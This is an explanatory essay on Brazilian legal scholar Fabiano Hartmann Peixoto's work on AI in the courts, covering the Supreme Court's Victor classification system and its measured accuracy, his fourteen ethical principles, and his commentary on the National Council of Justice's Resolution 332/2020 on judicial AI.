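# Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto on AI ethics, transparency and explainability in Brazilian courts

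## Brazilian courts, Project Victor and the start of his work on AI, 2018–2019

Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto is a Brazilian legal scholar who writes about artificial intelligence in the courts. He teaches at the Faculty of Law of the University of Brasília (UnB), where he also earned his doctorate, and he and his colleague Debora Bonat lead DR.IA, a research group and laboratory on law, rationality and AI. He came to the subject as academic coordinator of Project Victor, in which the university built a machine-learning system for Brazil's Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF). *Direito e Inteligência Artificial* (Hartmann Peixoto, 2020) lists his other posts, including coordinator of a second court project, Mandamus, and member of the AI ethics working group of the National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ), which sets administrative rules for most Brazilian courts.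 He proposed fourteen ethical principles in 2020, after Victor, and much of his writing since then is easier to follow if one knows what that system does.

### The backlog and the filter

At the end of 2016, a year before Victor began, Brazilian courts had 79.7 million cases pending. By 31 March 2024 they had 82,694,935, according to the CNJ count cited by Coelho (2025) in *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*. Maia Filho and Junquilho (2018) point out in *Projeto Victor* that the courts both received and closed 29.4 million cases in 2016, so the backlog stayed about the same. The two UnB lawyers partly blame the 1988 Constitution, which covers nearly every area of law in detail and has brought many disputes into court.

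Many of those disputes reach the STF. A losing party who sees a constitutional question in the case can file an extraordinary appeal (recurso extraordinário). In 2017, the court received 103,506 new cases of all kinds. The Supreme Court of the United States receives about 7,000 a year and decides about 100 of them in full session.

In 2004 Congress tried to limit the appeals reaching the STF with a constitutional amendment that created a requirement called general repercussion (repercussão geral). The appellant must now show that the question matters economically, politically, socially or legally beyond the parties to the case. The STF numbers each question it takes up as a "theme" and applies its ruling to later appeals that raise the same question. Theme 339, for instance, concerns judges' duty to give reasons for their decisions. The number of new cases fell for some years after the requirement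 came into full use in 2007, then returned to roughly its old level.

The filter also created work, because someone had to read each appeal and decide which theme, if any, it fell under. The STF estimated that this took 22,000 staff hours for the roughly 42,000 cases of a half-year, or about half an hour per case, according to Braz, Silva and colleagues (2018) in *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court*. Hartmann Peixoto gave a similar reason for the project in his 2020 account, which Coelho quotes. He wrote that staff were splitting their days between tedious, repetitive tasks, which bring errors and work-related illness, and tasks that need legal training.

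### From scanned appeal to numbered theme

The STF and the university started the project in late 2017, under the court's president, Justice Cármen Lúcia. They named it after Victor Nunes Leal, a justice of the 1960s who condensed the court's case law into short statements. The Faculty of Law coordinated the work, and software engineers and computer scientists built the models.

Victor depends on machine learning, which Hartmann Peixoto defines as a set of methods that automatically detect patterns in data and use them to make a projection or trigger an action. In supervised learning, people first label a set of examples, called the dataset, and the program learns to label new ones. He adds that the problem must be specific. A program that has mastered a difficult board game is no closer to suggesting a medical diagnosis. Victor's designers gave it two specific problems: identifying what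 kind of document a page belongs to and which theme an appeal raises.

An appeal reaches the STF as one or more PDF files. Most are scans of paper documents, with stamps, stains and handwriting, and about a tenth are single volumes that combine several documents without an index. Brazil has no unified electronic case system, so the files come from many different systems, some of them rather improvised. Hartmann Peixoto called this a critical factor for the project's success.

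The next step is to extract text from the files, as Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues (2020) describe in *VICTOR*. If a file contains only images, the program runs optical character recognition, which turns pictures of letters into text. If the file already contains text, the program checks its quality and uses character recognition where the text is poor. It then cleans the text by dropping very common words, reducing the others to their stems, and joining each reference to a statute into a single unit, so that "Lei 11.419" counts as one vocabulary item.

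Victor then sorts the documents. The law team had watched STF staff and found that they relied on five types: the lower court's collegiate decision, the extraordinary appeal itself, the motion a party files when a lower court refuses to send the appeal up, the court order, and the first-instance judgment. Everything else goes into a class called "Others". In 2021, Maia Filho and Junquilho recalled in *Inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário* that this sorter was not in the original plan and that the court urgently asked for it during the project.

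Victor then assigns themes to each appeal, the task for which the STF had commissioned the project. One appeal can raise several themes, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each theme. Each classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for the appeal, and the program assigns every theme that reaches 0.5. They worked with the 28 most frequent themes and put all the others into one residual class, so this version of Victor could not tell those other themes apart.

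### Measured accuracy

The early technical paper by Braz and colleagues lists Hartmann Peixoto last among its sixteen authors. Four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand. The researchers used 70 per cent of these to train a neural network, 20 per cent to adjust it and 10 per cent to test it. The network processed only the first 1,000 words or word-like units of each file, usually about a page, because character recognition was slow, taking a second per page. It reached an F1 score of 84 per cent.

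F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of documents given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of documents deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network correctly identified 44 of the 63 extraordinary appeals in the test set, a recall of 70 per cent, and misclassified 12 of the others as motions. It applied the extraordinary appeal label 57 times in all, so its precision was 77 per cent. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.93 for first-instance judgments. The network therefore performed worst on the document that opens a case at the STF, though 63 examples is a small sample.

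Luz de Araujo and colleagues, a group that did not include Hartmann Peixoto, then published the large dataset, which contained 45,532 appeals, 692,966 documents and about 4.6 million pages. A short 2019 article by Inazawa, Hartmann and colleagues, in *Projeto Victor*, had given about 952,000 documents from some 45,000 cases, and neither text explains the difference. The best models scored about 95 per cent at identifying document types when each class was weighted by its frequency, but a program that labelled every page "Others" would score 87 per cent because that class is so large. With all six classes counted equally, the best score was 71 per cent, or 75 per cent when the program also used neighbouring pages. The researchers consider the equal-weight average more informative. The drop from the 84 per cent reported by Braz and colleagues does not mean that the technique got worse, because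 Braz and colleagues had scored documents rather than single pages.

Results for themes were better. A method that adds up the results of many small decision trees scored 89.6 per cent weighted by frequency and 88.4 per cent as a plain average. Scores varied a good deal by theme, with 99.5 for Theme 951, a pay claim by federal civil servants, and 74.5 for Theme 339, on the duty to give reasons. Maia Filho and Junquilho explain such differences by arguing that a theme tied to one statute and one set of facts is easy to recognise, whereas a general complaint about procedure overlaps with others. The scores only partly support this, since Theme 660, on the right to be heard, is one of their examples of a hard theme but still reached 89.

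The court's experts expected the "Others" pages to add little to the identification of themes. Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained one model with those pages and one without, and tested both on 1,486 appeals. The model trained with the pages scored 90.3 per cent, against 84.6 per cent for the other. This result matters for dataset curation, the work of choosing, checking and correcting training data with the help of experts in the field, which Hartmann Peixoto emphasises in his 2020 book. Victor could not have existed without the lawyers' labels, but their judgement of what was relevant still needed testing.

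The highest published figure is an F1 of 0.927, which Maia Filho and Junquilho report for 27 themes and 22,600 cases. There is too little evidence to treat this as an improvement on 89.6. Their table lists 28 themes, not 27, and six of them are missing from the list in the dataset paper. Maia Filho and Junquilho also give no scores by theme and do not describe the test set.

### What the STF announced and what it put into use

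In August 2018 Cármen Lúcia announced that Victor was starting to operate and that it sorted appeals on the 27 most frequent themes with 84 per cent precision. The announcement seems to have been premature. Later that year, Maia Filho and Junquilho still described identifying themes as the project's next phase. Braz and colleagues published the same 84 per cent score for sorting documents, an easier task, so the minister's figure may have referred to that. In April 2019 Inazawa and colleagues, including Hartmann Peixoto, were still writing about what they hoped Victor would do once it was in production.

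The clearest account of how the system is used dates from June 2025, when the STF's technology department answered eleven written questions from Coelho for his master's dissertation. Victor is fully deployed, and the university no longer works on it. As soon as an extraordinary appeal enters the court's digital system, Victor suggests a theme, and an analyst decides whether it fits. The suggestions are right about 90 per cent of the time for the busiest themes. The court gave no figure for the others and did not explain how it calculates the 90 per cent, beyond saying that legal specialists check the results. Victor automatically stops suggesting themes that seldom come up.

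There are published measurements of Victor's accuracy, and a rough figure from the operator is in line with them, but there are no comparable measurements of the time it saves. The 22,000 hours are an estimate of the work people would have to do without Victor, and nobody has published how many hours they work with it. Maia Filho and Junquilho assert in their 2021 article that the system drastically reduces the time staff spend searching case law and case files, and they are certain that it contributed to the larger number of themes the STF decided in 2020. They offer no comparison of before and after. The second claim also seems odd, since Victor matches appeals to existing themes and has no part in deciding them. *Inteligência artificial para a redução do tempo de análise dos recursos extraordinários* (Prado and de Andrade, 2022) addresses the question of time saved, but it is a qualitative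 study of existing literature and cannot supply the missing measurement.

Coelho doubts that the gain is as large as the court supposes, because people still check every suggestion and the court now needs technical staff as well as lawyers. His doubt is reasonable, but he has no timings either, and checking a suggested theme may well be much faster than finding one from scratch. To settle this, someone would have to time analysts with and without the suggestions, including the time they lose on wrong ones.

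### Black box, transparency, explainability

Victor gives a concrete example of each of three terms that recur in Hartmann Peixoto's later work. One is "black box", a system whose inner workings are either closed to the people who use it or beyond their understanding, which are separate conditions. The theme classifier in the dataset paper used 500 decision trees and a vocabulary of up to 10,000 words. Anyone can download the data and train such a model, but still be unable to follow in their head how 500 trees add up to one score. The STF's working version is also closed, though the court told Coelho that it can open the code for an audit if its senior administration orders it.

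Transparency means openness about a system's purpose, data, risks, controls and results. The university's research does well on this measure. De Campos's project page, *Victor*, holds both data and source code, and the survey *Computational Law* (2025) still lists the dataset for other researchers to use. The STF is less open about the system it runs, and publishes no regular account of Victor's performance because, it says, Victor only makes suggestions.

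Explainability is narrower and means being able to give a person an understandable account of why the system produced a particular result, such as why it matched her appeal to Theme 339. A published accuracy table would not help her, but a list of the words that most influenced the result might. The law team had compiled keywords for each theme while preparing the data, but neither Braz and colleagues nor Luz de Araujo and colleagues built a way to produce such an account for a single appeal. An analyst who disagrees with a suggestion can reject it, which gives the appellant some protection if the analyst actually reads the appeal.

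### The 2019 book

While Victor was being built, Hartmann Peixoto wrote an introduction to the field, *Inteligência artificial e direito* (2019), with Roberta Zumblick Martins da Silva, who had co-written the 2018 paper on document sorting. The 150-page book is the first in DR.IA's series on law, rationality and AI. In the foreword, they say it grew out of the trial and error of a team of lawyers, software engineers and computer scientists.

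Its three parts are titled "Input", "Process" and "Output". The first deals with legal reasoning and with myths about AI, the second with algorithms and machine learning, and the third with changes in legal practice and the courts. The last chapter, about fifteen pages long, covers how to run a research and development project in AI and law. According to the table of contents, the ethical aspects of AI get about six pages in the first chapter, the dataset and machine bias about four, and algorithmic transparency one.

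## The ethical framework he set out in 2020

The year after that book, Hartmann Peixoto wrote two volumes alone that gave ethics far more space. *Direito e Inteligência Artificial* is a handbook that explains each idea in a page or half a page and includes his view of what can go wrong. *Inteligência Artificial e Direito: Convergência Ética e Estratégica* is a 170-page study of ethical guidelines from abroad. Its last chapter proposes an "ethical architecture" for AI in law, which includes the fourteen principles.

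### Bad data and unchecked results

Hartmann Peixoto describes the general risk of AI in law as a result that is opaque, rests on arbitrary criteria, conflicts with fundamental rights and deepens inequality. He thinks that most errors come from a badly curated dataset, or do harm because nobody has a way of detecting wrong results. He therefore does not consider opacity the main danger, although the algorithm that processes the data may be a black box. Past records contain people's prejudices as well as facts, so he calls dataset curation the most critical activity in AI development and wants curators who combine sampling methods and technical knowledge with expertise in the field.

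*O uso de inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário brasileiro* (Rosario, 2024), a master's dissertation that Hartmann Peixoto supervised, describes a well-known failure that fits this account. PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred photographs, turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a white man because its training photographs came largely from one group. In a 2023 CNJ survey of 91 Brazilian courts and three judicial councils, 90 responses named bias from training data as an ethical concern, and 71 named a lack of transparency in the algorithm's decisions. The survey did not count actual failures.

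COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a harder case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals than white defendants. The score drew on 137 questions, none of them about race, and the company kept the formula secret. ProPublica found the disparity by comparing scores with what defendants later did, which supports Hartmann Peixoto's emphasis on checking results. But the secrecy was also harmful because defendants with high scores could not find out how the program had reached them, and courts owe people reasons even when the result is right. Opacity can also hinder the checks Hartmann Peixoto relies on. Rosario cites two Brazilian researchers, Cozman and Kaufman, who note that bias is harder to detect when a trade secret protects the system.

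COMPAS also illustrates a kind of bias that his handbook leaves out. He says that bias usually results from poor curation, and the only other cause he gives is deliberate manipulation, such as faked evidence. But a program that predicts crime has to learn from recorded crime, which depends on who was caught. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, even complete and accurate records will make its residents look more dangerous. The mistake is to treat recorded crime as a measure of actual crime. Legal experts might notice this while curating the data, but they would have to be free to reject the prediction task itself as well as the data.

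Bias can also come from the way people use a system. Junquilho (2022) interviewed specialists for her doctoral thesis at UnB, *Aplicação de inteligência artificial ao direito*. One of them pointed out that a model trained on a single judge's decisions will copy that judge's prejudices. An engineer cannot overrule the judge, but can at least prevent the model from spreading those prejudices to other judges. Another interviewee said that balanced and diverse data would not end the problem, since a program that ignores race and sex can still disadvantage one group more than others. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, but they describe problems that better data curation would not solve.

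### Can people control the risks and correct the machine?

Hartmann Peixoto writes that all of these risks can be controlled in robust AI, his term for AI that is ethically and legally sound as well as technically reliable. This is nearly true by definition, because a system that kept discriminating would not count as robust. Testing the claim requires knowing what builders must do, which he partly addresses in his four stages of development.

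He also argues that a machine's results are easier to correct than a person's prejudices. He cites no study for this, but there is a good case for it. An engineer can run the same case twice with one fact changed, see whether the answer changes, and retrain the program, which nobody can do with a judge. Victor's researchers made a similar comparison when they trained the system with and without the "Others" pages. Rosario cites Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who think even an imperfect algorithm may do much better than human judgement, which is inconsistent and often biased. One of Junquilho's interviewees called bias in AI "ready-made lemonade", because a biased model exposes the prejudice in past decisions and gives people a chance to fix it.

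Somebody still has to notice the bias, agree that it is wrong and want to change it. Junquilho makes this point with a study by the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association, which found that criminal chambers of the São Paulo state court differ widely in how they decide appeals. Knowing about the differences does not remove them. A shared model can also do more damage than one judge, because its bias affects every court that uses it. I accept Hartmann Peixoto's claim about changing a program, but finding out that it needs changing may be as hard as it is with a person.

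### The four stages, with a worked example

The four stages are verification, validation, security and control. They closely match the headings in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, though Hartmann Peixoto cites it only for security and control. In that paper, verification concerns whether the builders built the system right, and validity concerns whether they built the right system.

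An invented example shows what each stage can catch. Suppose that a court receives 10,000 appeals and that 200 of them belong to a rare theme. A classifier never assigns that theme to any appeal, so it is right about the other 9,800:

accuracy = 9,800 / 10,000 = 98 per cent

recall for the rare theme = 0 / 200 = 0 per cent

Suppose also that a simple keyword search finds 150 of the 200 appeals and wrongly flags 150 others. It makes 200 errors (50 missed appeals and 150 false alarms), so its accuracy is also 98 per cent. But its recall is 75 per cent and its precision 50 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.6, compared with zero for the classifier.

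In **verification**, the builders check that the system meets its formal requirements and that its design has a sound basis. The classifier passes if the court asked only for 95 per cent accuracy, but fails if the court asked for a minimum recall on every theme.

Hartmann Peixoto changes the validation stage the most. He asks whether the court needs the system, and whether another system would be equally efficient with less risk. Constitutional courts ask a similar question when they consider whether a government could have reached its aim with a milder restriction of rights. He also places the ethical assessment at this stage. The keyword search should do better than the classifier here, provided that someone looks at the rare theme separately.

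The **security** stage covers attacks on the system and misuse that its builders can foresee. Even if the classifier resists every attack, staff could wrongly take a missing label as proof that an appeal does not belong to the theme.

He considers the **control** stage very important because the system's learning never ends. It includes audits, retraining and rules for handing work from the machine to a person. Whether staff find the fault depends on which appeals they check. If they review only appeals the classifier assigned to the rare theme, they will have nothing to review. If they check 100 appeals at random, they can expect to find about two from the theme, but there is a 13 per cent chance of finding none (0.98 to the power of 100). Once they know about the fault, they can retrain the classifier or leave the theme to people. The STF does something like this when Victor stops suggesting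 themes that seldom come up.

The data in this example are accurate, since the theme does make up 2 per cent of the appeals. The court's mistake was measuring success by overall accuracy. The four stages can catch this mistake even though his account of bias does not mention it. But he sets no thresholds and does not say which measures to use, so a court could complete all four stages and still approve the classifier.

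### The fourteen principles

*GPTs e Direito* (Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat, 2023) lists the fourteen principles in a footnote without explaining them. Rosario paraphrases seven from the 2020 study. Readers have to infer the meaning of the others from the handbook and the strategies she reports.

| Principle | What it asks for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial representation in development | Parity of representation in the training data, as protection against prejudice | Rosario |
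| Authenticity of datasets | Authenticity in the way people build the dataset | Rosario |
| Substantive justice | An active duty to bring about justice, inclusion and equity | Rosario |
| Republicanism | No deception and no obstacle to democratic control | Inferred |
| Social benefit | Benefits for the public, which builders should explain | Inferred |
| Precaution with the vulnerable | Specific protection for groups that a system could harm | Inferred |
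| Transparency | Responsible disclosure, so that people can understand and challenge results | Rosario |
| Security | Resistance to attack and to foreseeable misuse | Inferred |
| Accountability | Each person answers for their own part | Inferred |
| Protection | Safeguards and monitoring at every stage of development and use | Rosario |
| Permanent adjustment and guarantee of continuity | Checks and retraining for as long as the system runs | Inferred |
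| Data privacy | Safeguards for private and sensitive data, and a system for governing them | Rosario |
| Solidarity | Support for human relationships, and less vulnerability and isolation | Rosario |
| Cooperation | Shared solutions and joint work between institutions | Inferred |

Some of these principles overlap, such as security and protection, and others can conflict. For example, a court may need to know people's race or sex to check whether a dataset represents different groups fairly, but privacy is a reason not to collect that information. According to Rosario, Hartmann Peixoto holds that a system's level of impact helps determine which principle should prevail. This is sensible because a tool that sorts documents needs less scrutiny than one that suggests a criminal sentence, but it does not settle a conflict between two principles within a single high-impact system.

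Rosario applied some of the principles to Sabiá, a tool that UnB was developing with Brazil's Superior Labour Court to find similar cases. In its published answers to the CNJ survey, which she relied on, the court had named the sources of its training data and the methods it planned to use, but not the types of data. She concluded that the published information was necessary but not sufficient to satisfy some of the principles. Her study suggests that the principles can help an outsider see what is missing, but it could not show whether they improve a system, because Sabiá was not yet in use.

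### What he took from abroad

The table of contents of the 2020 study lists a section on the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and of the G20 group of large economies. It then lists the European Union's guidelines, followed by chapters on American, German and Canadian policy. Rosario's paraphrases show how closely Hartmann Peixoto followed some of these texts.

His Canadian chapter lists the ten principles of the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI (2018) in their original order: well-being, autonomy, privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion and diversity, care, responsibility, and sustainable development. The only real difference is that he writes "care" where the declaration has "prudence". His own principle of solidarity also comes from the declaration. Under both, AI should foster human relationships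 and reduce people's vulnerability and isolation.

The OECD's 2019 text contains five principles and five recommendations for governments. The principles set out the values that AI should respect: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency and explainability, robustness and security, and accountability. The recommendations include funding research, training workers and cooperating internationally. In the handbook, Hartmann Peixoto summarises only the recommendations, so its readers do not learn that the OECD includes transparency and explainability among its values. The longer study does seem to cover the values. It has a section on OECD and G20 principles, and its own principle of transparency, as Rosario paraphrases it, is almost identical to the OECD's summary: responsible disclosure, so that people can understand and challenge results.

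The 2019 European guidelines list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Hartmann Peixoto uses very similar language about a democratic and equitable society and support for the user, but he puts it among his "tactics", the practical recommendations at the end of his architecture.

### Explanation and human oversight

His scheme includes explainability and human oversight, but not among the fourteen principles. He places explanation under substantive justice. If an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, there must be a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. This requirement is almost word for word the eighth Asilomar principle, which AI researchers agreed on at a conference in California in 2017. Human oversight is one of the tactics, and someone must record it. The control stage also provides for handing work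 back to people.

Rosario reports that Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat discussed explainability more directly in another 2020 book. They based it on accountability and on auditability, meaning that someone can trace how a decision was reached. They did not think everyone had to understand the system in detail. This is reasonable, but an explanation that satisfies an auditor may mean little to the person whose appeal is at stake. That person would have to rely on the principle of transparency, under which people should be able to understand and challenge results.

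Junquilho treats explainability as a separate principle. She compared the research literature, the European and Brazilian rules on judicial AI, and her interviews, and found six shared principles: transparency, responsibility, equity, accountability, explainability and sustainability. Their Portuguese initials spell TREPES. Listing explainability separately makes it harder to overlook, and Rosario also did so when she assessed Sabiá.

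The difference is smaller than it looks, however. Junquilho notes that a right to explanation can mean information about a system's risks or an account of how it reached a particular result. She prefers the first, which she considers more effective and easier to apply. That is closer to transparency, and an appellant would not learn from it why a program had matched her case to a theme. Human oversight is not a separate item on her list either, although her interviewees all insisted that a person must review judicial decisions. She also found that the interviewees did not yet know how to put the principles into practice, and she recommended binding regulation.

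### Shared responsibility

Hartmann Peixoto wants everyone who develops or uses a system to share responsibility for it, in proportion to their part. Each person must apply the standards of robust AI in their own work. Those who don't, or who misuse the system deliberately or through negligence, must answer for it. He sees this as a middle way between banning AI and treating it mainly as a source of profit. He also argues that shared responsibility need not hold back innovation and may make people more willing to accept it.

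Junquilho's interviews give this last point some support. Some of the specialists felt insecure about developing AI for the law because no regulation defined who was responsible for what. Clear rules might encourage them, but a few interviews are not enough to show that such rules would lead to more or better systems.

Dividing the responsibility is harder. In the example of the 200 missed appeals, the court asked for overall accuracy, the engineers delivered it, the validators did not check the rare theme, and the staff trusted the missing label. Each could say the main fault was someone else's. Rosario describes this as the problem of "many hands", which gets worse when technical and legal staff work separately. The handbook makes each of them responsible for their own part, but it gives no method for working out the shares and does not say who should compensate an appellant for the delay.

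## Resolution 332/2020 and his commentary on it

In 2020, Hartmann Peixoto criticised Bill 5.051/2019, which also addressed who should answer for an AI system. Senator Styvenson Valentim had introduced the bill in September 2019. Its seven articles set out general principles for AI in Brazil, such as human dignity, equality, privacy and transparency. They also limited AI to assisting human decisions and made the "human supervisor" of a system liable for any damage it caused.

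In *Inteligência Artificial e Regulação* (2020), Hartmann Peixoto and Marina Coutinho, then a master's student in his research group, object to most of this. They complain that the bill did not define AI, a term that covers everything from phone assistants to weapons. Its principles were already in the Constitution, so they doubt that Brazil needed a new law to repeat them. It called for the gradual adoption of a technology that was already in homes, firms and government offices. It also left unclear who the supervisor was. If it was the user, a consumer might have to pay for damage done by a faulty product, and an employee, the person least able to afford it, might have to pay for damage done by an employer's system.

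Hartmann Peixoto and Coutinho call the idea of a responsible supervisor rhetorical, since people build AI to do some tasks on its own. They would rather regulate good practice in verification, validation, security and control. They are more cautious about court decisions, because judges cannot delegate their power to decide. For now, AI can only assist judges, and society would have to debate any change at length. They accept that good regulation would help, but want legislators to study the subject first.

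In 2020 he also wrote two chapters specifically about the courts with Fernanda de Carvalho Lage, another UnB researcher. One is called "Is It Time to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary?" The other, on ethical principles for AI in court systems, appeared in the collection *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao processo de tomada de decisões* by Pinto, Guedes and César (2020).

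In his 2020 handbook, Hartmann Peixoto describes three paths for AI in the courts. One is to prohibit, repress or even criminalise its use, and another is to treat it as a source of economic advantage. He prefers a more balanced path, on which rules and good habits reduce the risks and deal with any harm. This framing makes the choice easy, because few people would defend either of the other two paths. In practice, disputes are more often about particular uses, and a regulator can restrict one use while encouraging another. Resolution 332 does this to some extent, for example by requiring courts to get the CNJ's permission before introducing facial recognition.

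### The working group

In November 2019 the CNJ set up a working group to study the ethics of AI in the courts and propose rules. Six of its nine members were judges. The others were a legislative consultant from the Senate, a CNJ official and Hartmann Peixoto, the only academic. No member represented lawyers, public defenders or litigants, or served as a technical expert. On 21 August 2020 the CNJ adopted Resolution 332, which has 31 articles in ten chapters.

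Hartmann Peixoto printed the full text in his handbook the same year, with his comments beside each chapter. The handbook lists him as a member of the group, so readers can see that he helped prepare the text. His comments are short lists of points, and none criticises a provision. He also does not describe the group's discussions or the options it rejected, which only a member could have done. The comments are therefore useful for understanding what he valued in the resolution, but they are little help in judging its quality.

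He does not say which provisions he proposed, though some of the wording is close to his own. Article 8 calls for a "satisfactory explanation" that a human authority can audit. He had used the same phrase in his ethical framework, taking it from the Asilomar principles. The resolution also defines an AI model, which the Senate bill did not, and he praises this attention to terms because it helps people understand a new field.

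Eunice Prado, a Pernambuco state judge and another member of the group, has also written about the resolution. Her *Os Desafios do Controle Ético da Inteligência Artificial Aplicada pelo Juiz* draws on Hartmann Peixoto's 2020 ethics study for its account of the risks.

### What the CNJ took from the CEPEJ Charter

The resolution's preamble cites the CEPEJ Charter, an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems that a Council of Europe commission adopted in December 2018. Souza, who teaches law in Bahia and does not cite Hartmann Peixoto, compares the two texts provision by provision in *Ética e Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2022). He finds that the Charter clearly influenced the resolution, but that the resolution is much more detailed. Prado agrees, and notes that the Charter does little more than set out principles.

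| CEPEJ principle | Place in the resolution | What the CNJ added or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for fundamental rights | Chapter II, articles 4–6 | Added equal treatment of identical cases and representative data; left out the detail on fair hearings and judicial independence |
| Non-discrimination | Chapter III, article 7 | Added a check before use and the withdrawal of biased models; left out the advice to use machine learning against discrimination |
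| Quality and security | Chapters V and VI, articles 9–16 | Added registration with the CNJ and a stored dataset for each version of a model |
| Transparency, impartiality and fairness | Chapter IV, article 8 | Added a definition of transparency with six elements |
| User control | Chapter VII, articles 17–19 | Made every AI proposal non-binding; left out the litigant's right to object |

Amorim (2024) criticizes the missing detail on fair hearings, among other things, in *Estratégias de Governança do Uso da Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a master's dissertation that Hartmann Peixoto supervised and Lage examined.

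The right to object may be the more serious omission. The Charter lets a litigant refuse to have AI process her case and ask for a court to hear it directly, while the resolution only entitles her to know that the court is using AI. The CNJ could answer that she has nothing to refuse because a person always examines the AI's proposal, but that answer is convincing only if the examination is thorough.

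Other provisions have no counterpart among the Charter's principles. Courts must deposit their models on Sinapses, a shared platform run by the CNJ, and may not build a tool that duplicates another court's. Hartmann Peixoto welcomes this as a way to promote cooperation, which is also one of his fourteen principles.

### Checking for bias

Under article 7, a court must check a model for prejudice before putting it into use. The court must correct any discriminatory bias it finds. If it cannot remove the bias, it must stop using the model and record its reasons. Hartmann Peixoto comments that bad experiences abroad made discrimination a central concern. He adds that approvals and seals of this kind fit with research on how to increase the benefits of AI. He has an interest in the idea, since he coordinates ConFIA, an academic project on the ethical certification of AI.

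Courts must withdraw a biased model, but Article 7 is vague about how to check for bias. Suppose that a tool for spotting urgent requests misses 10 per cent of those from private lawyers and 12 per cent of those from public defenders. Article 7 does not specify whether a gap of two percentage points is discriminatory, how many requests the court must examine or who should examine them, so one court could approve the tool while another withdraws it.

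Article 7 also requires the same check for every system, whether it sorts documents or proposes judgments, because the resolution does not grade systems by impact. According to Prado, Hartmann Peixoto's 2020 study grades impact from light to very high, depending on how hard it would be to reverse the system's result.

Article 20 requires courts to seek diversity of gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability and age, among other characteristics, in the teams that build AI systems, at every stage from planning to use. They can depart from this only with a reasoned decision, for instance if they lack suitable staff. Hartmann Peixoto is pleased that the article turns an ethical standard, "substantial representation", into a legal one. He also uses this term for the representative data required by article 6, but the two safeguards are different. A diverse team may notice a gap in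 the data that others would miss, but it cannot fill the gap if the court never recorded the information.

Amorim thinks article 20 gives too little weight to professional background. It requires interdisciplinary teams but mentions only information technology and unspecified "other areas", whereas she wants a clear place for the humanities. Prado argues that, however diverse the team, the judge who relies on the tool must also be able to recognise discrimination.

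### What courts must disclose

Article 8 defines transparency by six elements:

1. responsible disclosure that takes account of the sensitivity of court data;
2. a statement of the model's aims and intended results;
3. a record of known risks and of the measures against them;
4. the possibility of finding out why the tool caused harm;
5. an account of how people can audit the tool and certify good practice;
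6. a satisfactory explanation, which a human authority can audit, of any decision the model proposes.

Resolution 332/2020 treats explainability as part of transparency. Hartmann Peixoto considers the clarity of this definition one of the resolution's most important features. He also values its emphasis on auditing, because an AI system needs constant monitoring and adjustment.

Souza finds article 8 much less clear. The first element does not specify whether courts should disclose the training data, the software or each use of AI in a case. It also uses "sensitivity" loosely, since Brazil's data protection law reserves "sensitive data" for matters such as health, religion and ethnic origin, which many court records do not contain. More seriously, article 8 defines transparency without ordering courts to provide it. Article 25 requires "total transparency", but only in accountability, and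 a court could argue that this excludes the design stage.

Souza is right about the first element. His argument about the missing duty is weaker, because article 7 requires courts to correct any model that conflicts with the resolution's principles, and article 26 provides for punishment when someone breaks them. A judge could reasonably count transparency among those principles, although one sentence in article 8 would have settled the matter.

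In his comments on articles 4 to 6, Hartmann Peixoto adds that transparency does not mean opening everything to everyone, because other principles, such as privacy, also apply. Sealed family cases and litigants' medical records are clear examples. Souza reaches a similar conclusion by reading the resolution as a compromise between openness and intellectual property, in which courts disclose a tool's purpose, performance and risks but need not publish all its code. Private companies have a stake in this. Prado cites a survey by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian research institution, which found that courts had developed 13 of their 64 AI projects with private firms.

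The two reasons justify different kinds of secrecy. Privacy may justify withholding a case file but not an error rate. Hartmann Peixoto's remark would be more useful if he said who should see what. Amorim recommends a scheme by Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso that does this, with separate questions for litigants, citizens, judges, technical staff and the CNJ. Amorim would require that the general public be told at least a tool's purpose, type and possible effects on a case.

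### The judge's control and the explanation

Under article 17, judges and court staff must be able to review both an AI proposal and the data behind it, and the proposal may not bind them. Under article 18, courts must tell litigants and lawyers in clear language when they use AI, and stress that the competent authority always examines the AI's proposals. Hartmann Peixoto comments that AI should relieve staff of tedious work and remain open to their review. About informing litigants, he says only that courts need to put the transparency rules into effect.

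These articles require the kind of human supervision that he and Coutinho had called rhetorical in the Senate bill. He does not discuss the change, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a judge already has a legal duty to decide the case, whereas the bill's supervisor could have been almost anyone.

Prado analyses the rules and the literature to examine what this control demands of a judge, and she notes a lack of research on how AI affects judges' conduct. A judge has to find errors, work out whether they came from the data or the processing, and recognise discrimination by race or gender. She therefore wants judges trained in data protection, gender and race as well as technology, but saw no consistent effort by courts or judicial schools to provide this training.

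Judges' workload may create another difficulty. By her figures, Brazilian courts had 77.1 million pending cases at the end of 2019 and 22,706 judicial posts, of which 4,615 were vacant. That is more than 4,000 cases for each serving judge. With so many cases, even a well-trained judge will be tempted to accept a plausible draft, which Prado warns against. Amorim points out that COMPAS, too, only assists judges, who still make the whole decision themselves. Knowing that proposals are non-binding is therefore not enough to tell how often judges reject them.

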